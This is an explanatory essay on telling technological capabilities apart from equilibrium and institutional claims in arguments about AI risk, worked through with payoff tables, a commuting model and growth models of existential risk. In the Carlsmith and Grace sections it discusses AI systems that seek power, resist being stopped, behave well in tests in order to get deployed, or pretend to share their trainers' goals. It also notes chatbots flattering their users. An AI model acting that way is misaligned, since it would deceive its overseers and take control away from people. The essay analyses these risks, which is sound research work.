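# Separating what technology allows from what people will do in arguments about advanced AI

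## What is the difference between what a technology allows and what people will do with it?

Arguments about the future of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually mix claims about the technology with claims about its consequences. The first kind covers what AI systems can do, what they cost and how quickly they improve. The second covers what happens once people, firms and governments have responded to the technology and to one another, such as whether states race to build it, whether wages fall and whether wars become more likely. Knowing what a machine can do is not enough to predict how people will use it, because that also depends on what they want, what the law punishes and what they expect others to do. Economists routinely separate these two kinds of claim. They specify the technology and everything else they take as given, then work out what people would choose.

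Technological determinism is the habit of inferring social outcomes directly from the technology. In its strong form, it holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually causes catastrophe, credits this outlook with drawing attention to hard limits, such as the energy a robot needs, but faults it for understating how much institutions and interests steer technology.

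### The vocabulary

A model is a simplified description of a situation, exact enough to reason from. A *primitive* is anything the modeller takes as given. The usual primitives are technology, people's preferences, their starting resources, the information each person has when acting, and the rules of play (who may do what, and in which order). Game theorists, who study choices that depend on other people's choices, can use a shorter list. *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne 2002), a draft textbook chapter, defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's preferences over every combination of actions. Technology is still part of this description because it helps determine which actions exist and what each leads to.

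In 1962 the economist Leonid Hurwicz separated the "environment", meaning people's preferences, their initial holdings and what producers are able to make, from the "mechanism", meaning the institutions through which a society organises exchange and production (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018, *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*). The set-up also includes who knows what. In a Nobel lecture, Hurwicz describes decentralised processes in which each person or firm starts out knowing only its own preferences, technology or resources. Following Hurwicz's distinction, a *technological primitive* is a claim about what is possible, at what cost and how fast, whoever chooses to do it. An *institutional assumption*, which the modeller also takes as given, is a claim about laws, enforcement, ownership or who may act.

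An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, as long as no one can do better by changing alone. An *equilibrium claim* is a claim about the outcome once everyone has responded to the technology and to each other.

A quantity is *exogenous* if the modeller fixes it from outside, and *endogenous* if the model determines it. *Unit 2 Technology and incentives* of the free online textbook CORE Econ illustrates both with Thomas Malthus's account of farming and population, in which the state of technology is exogenous, while living standards and population are endogenous. Better farming raises incomes, higher incomes raise the population, and the larger population pushes incomes back down to subsistence. Anyone who predicted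 a lasting rise in living standards from the lasting improvement in technology would therefore have been wrong.

Whether a quantity is exogenous or endogenous depends on the modeller's decision, so the same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) classes a growth model as exogenous if it takes steady technological improvement as given and does not try to explain it, though everyone accepts that the improvement has causes.

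### Two neighbours and a weapon

Ada and Ben farm on opposite sides of a stream. Each owns a weapon good enough to raid the other's barn, and each must decide whether to raid without knowing what the other has decided. Each outcome has a score for each farmer, which measures how good it is for them, all things considered. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one raids, the raider gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both raid, each gets 1.

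| | Ben holds back | Ben raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ada raids** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben holds back, Ada gets 4 by raiding and 3 by holding back. If Ben raids, she gets 1 by raiding and 0 by holding back. She does better to raid in either case, and so does Ben, whose position mirrors hers. So both raid and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. No other cell in the table is an equilibrium, because if both hold back, either would gain by raiding, and if only one raids, the other would gain by raiding too. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

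The raiding depends on the village's rules as well as on the weapon. If a watchman reports every raid on a neighbour who held back, and the village fines the raider 2, the lone raider's payoff drops from 4 to 2. Raiding a fellow raider carries no fine, so the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Ben holds back | Ben raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ada raids** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

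If Ben holds back, Ada now prefers to hold back too, since 3 beats 2, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. If Ben raids, she still prefers to raid, since 1 beats 0, so mutual raiding remains one. This is a case of *multiple equilibria*, where the same primitives are consistent with more than one stable outcome. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives the everyday example of driving. It is stable for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right, and facts about cars don't determine which happens. The unit also shows how people who choose independently can get stuck in the worse of two equilibria because of what a family happened to grow in the past.

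The payoffs alone do not determine which outcome Ada and Ben will reach, and Osborne calls the theory "neutral" on the matter. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If we treat the payoffs as quantities that Ada can average, we can calculate how much trust she needs. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to Ben holding back. Holding back then brings her 3*p* on average, and raiding brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one half. One village could therefore live in peace while people in another, with identical weapons, watchmen and fines, raid each other because they expect to be raided.

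Osborne uses the payoffs of the second table to model the "security dilemma" between two countries. The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier explained this dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) lists conditions that make mutual restraint more likely, including smaller gains from exploiting the other side and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. The village's fine reduces the gains but does not by itself make Ada or Ben expect the other to cooperate. Jervis also observes that inspection can help when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. The first table does not meet that condition, because Ada would raid even if she knew for certain that Ben was holding back, so a watchman with no power to fine would achieve nothing.

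The wording of the fine also matters, even though the weapon is the same in every version. If the village had fined every raider, provoked or not, mutual raiding would have brought each of them −1. Each would then have done better by holding back, whatever the other did, and mutual restraint would have been the only equilibrium. Detection is also a technology if the watchman relies on a camera, but the village still has to collect the fines.

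The same structure applies to AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between human authorities and a highly capable AI system. If the AI benefits from attacking, conflict is the only equilibrium; otherwise, the game has both a peaceful equilibrium and a dangerous one.

### Six sentences about AI

Real arguments seldom come with payoff tables, and much of the trouble starts with a *mixed premise*, a single sentence that asserts both a fact about technology and an outcome of people's choices. A rough test for finding one is to ask whether the sentence would still be true if everyone concerned chose differently. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that can write a program can still write it if nobody ever asks, so the claim that it can is about the technology alone.

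| Sentence | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI agent can complete, half the time, software tasks that take an expert eight hours." | Technological primitive | A tester can check it whoever uses the agent, and for whatever purpose. |
| "No AI system may approve a prescription refill on its own." | Institutional assumption | It states what the law permits. The software may be quite able to do it. |
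| "The United States and China will sabotage each other's AI projects." | Equilibrium claim | Being able to sabotage is not enough. The forecast is about what both governments will choose, given what each stands to gain or lose. |
| "Chatbots will go on flattering their users." | Equilibrium claim | Developers could train them otherwise. The forecast is about what firms sell and what users reward. |
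| "AI will replace most programmers within five years." | Mixed premise | Software must become able to do the work, and employers must then choose it over people. |
| "AI makes cyberattacks cheap and therefore common." | Mixed premise | "Cheap" is about cost. "Common" depends on what attackers want and how defenders respond. |

The sentence about chatbots is the most likely to mislead a reader because it looks like a plain description of a machine. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) draws much the same distinction. AI systems that mix up facts or fall for silly tricks have technical faults, which the large developers have worked hard to fix. Flattery persists, according to the piece, because developers choose to train models that please.

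The sentence about sabotage comes from a worked model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, treats the contest between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. It derives mutual sabotage as the equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would yield the most growth. This claim is no softer than one about technology, because the result follows mathematically from the payoffs. One may still dispute whether the payoffs are right and whether the two governments really play only once.

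### Different evidence, different remedies

Claims about what a technology allows and claims about what people will do with it need separate support. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures what agents can do by giving them software tasks and timing human experts on the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that succeeding half the time on eight-hour tasks does not mean an agent can automate all jobs, because the tasks come mostly from software and related fields, they are tidier than real work, and the human comparison is a newcomer without background knowledge. These reasons all concern capability, so even before considering what employers will decide, the test score is not enough to show that AI will replace most programmers.

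In a March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the tasks AI could speed up with the tasks people used Claude for at work. Based on earlier researchers' ratings, a language model could at least double the speed of 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. Claude's recorded use at work covered 33%. The gap does not measure reluctance exactly, because the ratings date from early 2023, the usage figure excludes other companies' models, and tasks where Claude only assists a person count for half. But it does show why a feasibility score cannot serve as a forecast of use. For example, authorising drug refills was rated fully feasible, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. According to the study, legal constraints, software requirements and human checking are among the things that can hold such uses back.

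There can be a long lag between when a technology can do a task and when people widely use it for that task. An essay in ProMarket distinguishes how fast AI becomes technically able to do a task from how fast it is deployed. It gives the example of electricity, which could power factories in 1882 but took decades to show up in productivity statistics because owners first had to rebuild their factories around electric motors.

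Supporting an equilibrium claim requires defending the primitives, showing that the choices follow from them, and then looking at how people behave. In one experiment that Osborne reports, subjects played the Prisoner's Dilemma twenty times against changing opponents, and 78% of them chose the selfish action in the last ten rounds. In other experiments where subjects could talk face to face, the share ranged from 29% to 70%. Osborne interprets these results cautiously, because subjects who care about each other's winnings are playing a different game from the one the experimenter wrote down. Studying the technology would not resolve this doubt, because it concerns people's preferences, which are primitives.

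The other reason to separate what a technology allows from what people will do is that a policy can change one without changing the other. The village's fine changed what could happen between Ada and Ben without changing their weapons. A ban on the best weapons could change the technology without changing the outcome. Suppose it cuts a lone raider's payoff in the first table from 4 to 3.5. Raiding still beats restraint, 3.5 to 3, and both still raid. Mutual restraint would become an equilibrium only if the ban brought that payoff down to 3 or less. (Economists use the term comparative statics for changing one primitive and seeing how the equilibrium moves.) Prescription refills may work the same way. If the law is what keeps AI from approving them, a more capable model will not change who signs, but a new law could change it overnight with the models we already have.

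## How do economists get from assumptions to predicted outcomes?

The story of Ada and Ben started with the payoffs given. Economists usually have to work out payoffs from something more basic, such as costs, prices or travel times, in a fairly standard order. A commuting example shows the steps with easy arithmetic.

### A road and a train

An economic model starts from assumptions, called primitives. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people travel from a suburb into a city every morning. The train always takes 40 minutes. The road takes 20 minutes when it is empty and slows as it fills, taking 20 + *n*/20 minutes with *n* drivers. Everyone owns a car, cares only about travel time and chooses freely between driving and taking the train.

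The modeller then picks a solution concept, a rule for choosing which possible outcome to predict. Nash equilibrium is the usual choice when people decide for themselves. Here it means that nobody could save time by switching, so the road and the train must take equally long. Setting 20 + *n*/20 equal to 40 gives 400 drivers.

Next, the modeller checks whether an equilibrium exists and whether it is the only one. The road takes 20 minutes with no drivers and 70 with all 1,000, and it slows with each extra car, so the travel time is 40 minutes at only one number of drivers. (399 drivers is technically an equilibrium too, because the next person would gain nothing by switching, but economists ignore differences of one person.) The model determines how many people drive but not which ones. If no equilibrium existed, the model would make no prediction. If there were several, as in Ada and Ben's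 village after the watchman arrived, the modeller would need another reason to expect one of them.

The last step is comparative statics. Suppose the city doubles the road's capacity, so that the drive takes 20 + *n*/40 minutes. In the new equilibrium there are 800 drivers and the drive still takes 40 minutes, so nobody arrives any earlier.

That disappointing result depends on the solution concept. A dispatcher who assigned commuters to routes to minimise their total travel time would send only 200 people by the road before it was widened and 400 afterwards, and they would arrive in 30 minutes in both cases. Widening the road would then double the time saved each morning, from 2,000 minutes to 4,000. The improvement therefore saves time only if the city has a dispatcher or a toll with the same effect. The best-known models of growth and catastrophe assume something like a dispatcher.

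### Why past behaviour can mislead

Suppose the city's engineers had counted cars for ten years before widening the road and found 400 every morning. If they treated this number as a fixed fact about the suburb, they would predict a drive of 20 + 400/40, or 30 minutes, on the new road. They would be wrong by 10 minutes, even though they had counted correctly. The number of cars depended on how the old road compared with the train, and widening the road changed that comparison.

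In his 1976 paper "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique", Robert Lucas objected to the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. The models' builders had estimated from past data how households and firms responded to taxes, prices and incomes. Lucas argued that these estimates summarised decisions people had made under the old policies, and that a new policy would change those decisions and therefore the estimates. His argument became known as the Lucas critique.

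One of the paper's examples is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the data of earlier decades, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could raise employment by allowing more inflation. But if inflation raises employment only when people don't expect it, the policy stops working once they learn to expect it. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment in the United States rose together.

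Many economists responded by building models from things a policy is less likely to change, mainly preferences and technology, and deriving behaviour from those. The critique applies when a forecaster extends a pattern of behaviour, such as how quickly firms adopt new software, into a period when the costs and rules that produced it have changed. A pattern can still hold if those conditions stay the same. If the city had only repainted the road, 400 would have remained an excellent forecast.

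### Which false assumptions matter

No real commuter cares only about travel time, and economists have long disagreed about whether unrealistic assumptions like this are a problem for a model. In a 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics", Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In one of his examples, we can correctly predict where the leaves on a tree will be densest by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can, even though leaves don't try to do this.

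Paul Samuelson, another leading economist, objected that a theory's assumptions are among its own implications, so a theory with false assumptions already has some false implications. There is a more practical difficulty for anyone modelling advanced AI. Friedman's test needs a record of predictions to check, and nobody has a record of economies in which machines can do all human work. (Some critics go further and argue that economists' standard assumptions fail for AI altogether.)

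Dani Rodrik's *Economics Rules* (2015) offers a test that people can apply in advance. Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. For example, a higher cigarette tax raises the price whether many firms sell cigarettes or only a few, so assuming perfect competition is harmless when predicting the tax's effect on price. But the same assumption is critical when predicting how a price cap affects output. Under a cap, competitive firms will produce less, while a monopolist may produce more because it can no longer gain by holding back supply.

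In the road example, the exact congestion formula is not critical, because the result would be the same for any wider road that could still fill up until it was as slow as the train. The assumption that enough people are free to switch is critical. If 600 of the commuters had no car, the number of drivers would stay at 400, and the engineers' forecast of 30 minutes would be right. The assumption that people care only about time falls in between. If some people enjoy driving more than others, the wider road saves some time, though less than the engineers expected.

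### Deriving a society from one machine

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most ambitious use of this method on a future technology. Hanson, an economist, takes one technology as given, the brain emulation or "em". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before anyone builds comparable AI by other means, and that nobody understands the scans well enough to do more than tweak them. He also makes an institutional assumption, that governments regulate ems lightly.

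Most of the rest of the book consists of equilibrium claims. Hardware owners profit from making another copy of a good worker as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run, so competition pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware. Employers can copy whomever they like, so most ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. Ems can run much faster than human brains, so long-distance communication feels slow to them and they crowd into dense cities. The economy doubles in size every few weeks or months. Humans can no longer compete for work, and those who have investments live off them.

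The main criticism concerns the premise that emulation comes first. Since the book appeared, companies have built AI systems that do a great deal of skilled work by training them on data, while nobody has emulated a human brain. By Rodrik's test, this undermines only part of the book. The argument about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy, whether or not they began as brain scans. The predictions about ems' families, friendships and retirement depend on minds being human and hard to redesign, so they mostly fail if engineers can build minds to order. Hanson distinguished his conditional forecast from his unconditional one, estimating that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 5% overall.

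### When richer societies buy enough safety

Hanson works mostly in prose. Economists who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss) have put the same kind of argument into equations, so we can remove society's response and see what changes.

This line of work began with Aschenbrenner's student draft *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), which found that risk could first rise and then fall as an economy grows. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the turning point as a "pivot to safety", when a wealthy society accepts slower growth in return for a better chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in the fullest published treatment, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*.

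In their main model, technology has a level *A*, which is also the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. A planner chooses *x*, the fraction of this potential that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. The key equation gives the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year:

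hazard rate = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *k* is a constant. A positive *α* means that advancing technology makes the world more dangerous if policy doesn't change. The model also assumes that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that people could reduce the danger by keeping their consumption where it is and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Finally, *β* is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before. All of these are claims about what is possible, whoever is in charge.

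The planner's preferences depend on a number *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches an upper limit. The planner also discounts the future, possibly steeply, so the result does not rely on unusual concern for distant generations.

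Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that there is one best path for the planner to follow. At first people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal, and the planner gives up nothing for safety, so the hazard rate rises with technology. After a certain date the planner starts making sacrifices, and from then on keeps the following two things equal:

*C*^(1 − *γ*) = *β* × hazard rate × value of the future

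*C* is actual consumption. The left side measures the wellbeing lost by giving up another 1% of consumption, and the right side measures the safety gained. Suppose *γ* is 1.5. The left side then halves whenever consumption quadruples. The value of the future has a ceiling, so in the long run the hazard rate has to halve too. It keeps falling fast enough that the total risk over all future time stays finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

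With *γ* below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. With *γ* exactly 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent catastrophe. So in this model long-run survival is possible only if *γ* is greater than 1. Because *γ* describes what people want, long-run survival could be possible for one society and impossible for another with identical technology, including identical means of making it safe.

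The paper's worked example sets *γ* at 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, and the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard rate begins to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%.

### Taking the response away

If *x* instead stays at 1, so that nobody gives up any consumption for safety, and every other number in the example stays the same, the hazard rate rises by 2% a year indefinitely. The chance of survival falls to one half after about 135 years and to 1% after about 227, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The technology is the same in both calculations, so the 65% comes entirely from people's response.

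A policy response that ignores the technology can be nearly as bad as no response. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy tightens on a fixed timetable, whatever scientists invent. The hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* falls as policy tightens, in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)² at time *t*. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, policy tightens too slowly to keep the total risk finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

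Under the best policy, however, faster progress makes survival more likely. In the worked example, a sudden ten-year jump in technology today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten dangerous years and brings forward the time when people are rich enough to want safety. If technology instead froze with the hazard rate at 0.1% a year, the risk would never go away, and there would be an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years.

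The result applies when all technology arrives sooner in the same order, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that bringing forward a risky technology without its safeguards can raise the total risk. They also warn against using the paper to argue against regulation, since one of the main ways growth helps in the model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

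The result also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Nuclear weapons threaten the world for as long as they exist, so it makes sense to quickly develop whatever would make them harmless. But if the danger is that an experiment might go wrong, it is safest never to run it. For this second kind of danger, the paper finds that faster progress can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which it isn't if a risky technology already exists. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

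The model also assumes that a single planner weighs consumption against safety for the entire world and carries out the decision. It contains no rival states or companies, each hoping that somebody else will pay for safety. The 2024 paper concedes that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of faster growth may shrink or even reverse. But it argues that slower progress would reduce the total risk from existing technologies only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. It calls for more research on how policy goes wrong, and cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments already spend far less on preventing catastrophes than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. The model therefore describes what a well-governed world would do as it grew richer, and separate evidence is needed to claim that the real world will do the same.

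### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a simpler question about AI in particular. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. When society switches the AI off, the danger ends. The best moment to stop is when

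*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

The left side, *v*, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The right side is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises until the gamble is no longer worth taking.

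If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on *γ*.

| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5. This is already below 6, so society should never turn the AI on, whichever of these values *γ* takes. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer depends on the risk. When *γ* is 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2%, a change well within the range of expert disagreement, reduces the time society should use the AI from forty years to zero.

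Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. With *γ* at 2, society should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption, delivered at once, raises that limit only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk under 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

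These results are about what society should choose. Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, reports Jones's caution that they are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Jones also points out that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, they could keep running AI long after most people would have switched it off.

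### When the AI controls the response

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach gloomier conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider a world in which AI has taken over the most important decisions, including those about safety. In one scenario, economic growth gradually makes extinction more likely. If the AI can revise its goals when this becomes clear, they expect it to invest in safety, as the human planner does. If its goals became fixed before anyone noticed the danger, it may never invest in safety, and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

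Faster growth then shortens the time humanity can expect to survive. In one version of the model, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the expected time until extinction is √(π / (2*εg*)), where *g* is the growth rate and *ε* is how strongly consumption raises the hazard. With an illustrative *ε* of 0.001, humanity can expect about 125 years if the economy grows by 10% a year and about 72 if it grows by 30%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, faster growth instead improves the chance of survival, because a planner is willing to spend the gains on safety.

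Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much immediate extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of 45% if *γ* is 1, 0.28% if *γ* is 1.5, and about 0.001% if *γ* is 2. At low values of *γ* and of the discount rate, the calculation gives no answer, because total wellbeing is infinite with or without the AI and the planner cannot compare the two.

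The figure of 0.001% is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4.9% for the same *γ*. Much of the gap comes from the assumed level of consumption at which life would be worth no more than death. Jones sets this level so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which for *γ* equal to 2 puts it at one seventh of present American consumption. Growiec and Prettner's published figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times this level. People so far above it have almost nothing left to gain from growth, so hardly any gamble looks worthwhile to them. Replacing only the 47,000 in Growiec and Prettner's formula with Jones's 7 raises the acceptable risk from about 0.001% to about 8%, which makes this assumption critical in Rodrik's sense.

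Their recommendation to spend much more on AI safety is better supported than the number, because it also follows from the value ordinarily placed on a life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even if future generations were given no weight.

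Actual spending is far lower. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, little more than a millionth of global consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many efforts that also serve other purposes. But even a figure a thousand times higher would be well short of 1% of consumption. This might be a policy failure, or the world might not yet be rich enough for the pivot to safety, since the planner in their worked example would also be spending nothing today. That example sets *β* at 2, a value they chose partly to make the curve easy to see. When they estimate *β* from Shulman and Thornley's figures on what safety spending could achieve, they get more than 86. If safety is that cheap, a sensible planner would start paying for it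 much earlier, and it is harder to justify today's low spending by saying the world is still too poor.

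## Which premises in the best-known AI risk arguments are about technology?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote their assumptions as equations, so readers can see which ones describe technology and which describe what people want. Most of the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are written in prose, and many of their premises combine the two. Separating them lets us replace one premise with another and check how much of the conclusion still follows.

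### Carlsmith's six premises

One of the most detailed versions is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system like this with the wrong objectives might try to take power from people and resist attempts to stop it. The argument doesn't require any single system to have a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals).

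The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The figures are Carlsmith's from 2021.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Technological primitive | It concerns what engineers can do and at what cost, though the date also depends on how much people spend on research. |
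| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Equilibrium claim | What a developer gains depends on what customers, rivals and regulators do. |
| Difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Mixed | "Harder to build" is about engineering. "Attractive" is about the people deciding. |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Mixed | The systems must have this tendency, and people must deploy them anyway. |
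| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Equilibrium claim | It is the outcome of a contest between AI systems and people trying to stop them. |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement | It concerns how good the future would be without humans in charge. |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%.

The incentives premise is about a market, but Carlsmith supports it mostly with claims about technology. The main claim is that planning is useful for many of the jobs people want done. Another is that planning systems may be the cheapest kind to build, even if customers don't care how the work gets done. Similarly, if the only cheap tables are made of flammable wood, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables even if buyers would pay the same for fireproof ones. Carlsmith gives the premise a 20% chance of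 being false, mainly because these jobs may not need planning. The claim about market incentives has less support, because a strict liability law could remove the incentive without making planning less useful.

Carlsmith's difficulty premise depends on what people will choose to deploy as well as on engineering. An appendix shortens the argument to three premises and drops the one about incentives. The probability of the difficulty premise then falls from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying.

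Carlsmith also recognizes that an unsafe technology need not cause accidents. If nobody could build planes that stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, and few would die in crashes. Drug companies compete to be first to market, and this hasn't destroyed drug safety, possibly because of regulation and the threat of lawsuits. Carlsmith expects AI to be harder to handle. A system might pass every test and misbehave only later, perhaps because it behaved well in order to get deployed. Developers who take a risk bear only part of the harm, and competition may push cautious ones to cut corners. Only a few developers need to be careless for a dangerous system to be deployed. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%.

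If AI developers turn out to behave like drug companies, and this cuts the probability of the damage premise from 65% to 10%, the total falls from about 5% to 0.8% with the same technology. Changing the feasibility premise has a smaller effect, since the total would rise only to 8% if such systems were certain to become feasible by 2070. Both calculations hold the other premises fixed, which is too simple. If the systems arrived very soon, people would have less time to learn from early, minor failures, so the probabilities further down the table should rise too.

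In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell whether Carlsmith had changed his mind about machines or about people. The single numbers that public figures give for the chance of disaster have the same problem, since two people could give the same number and disagree about every premise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses.

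### The basic case and its gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, condenses the argument to three steps and looks for holes in it. For most of the holes, Grace sketches how the world might look if that hole turned out to matter, which is an informal version of comparative statics (changing one assumption and comparing the outcomes).

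| Step | Kind | A gap about technology | A gap about choices or institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals | Mixed | Training may produce systems that pursue goals only loosely. | Buyers may prefer predictable systems. |
| Those goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe | Mainly technological | Systems that learn from human examples may end up with values close enough to ours. | Customers may have little use for systems with very long-term goals. |
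| Systems with bad goals will probably take control of the future | Equilibrium claim | AI may improve slowly, or find little room to do better than people. | AI systems may own nothing and earn nothing. |

The step about goals depends on how single-mindedly a system pursues them. A perfect maximiser would take every effective opportunity to further its goal, so it would have a reason to control anything that could help or interfere, including us. A system built from a huge number of learned habits could tidy a house very well without looking for new ways to make it tidier. Which kind of system training produces is a question about technology, but buyers also affect which kind companies sell. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as the basic case implies, they should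 also cause plenty of smaller accidents, which would put customers off.

Grace also imagined an economy in which people mostly wanted tools like the text and image generators of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That now looks less likely, since developers have built agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But an agent can do a long task without being anything like a maximiser, so the gap remains.

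The step about bad goals is closer to pure engineering. One argument for it is that human values are fragile. If we described them to a machine and forgot to mention boredom, its ideal future might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people forget things when they write a list from memory, but image generators learn what faces look like from examples and hardly ever leave out the nose. This answers the original argument well, but it doesn't cover a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the goals its trainers want. Grace accepts that such a system could have almost any values.

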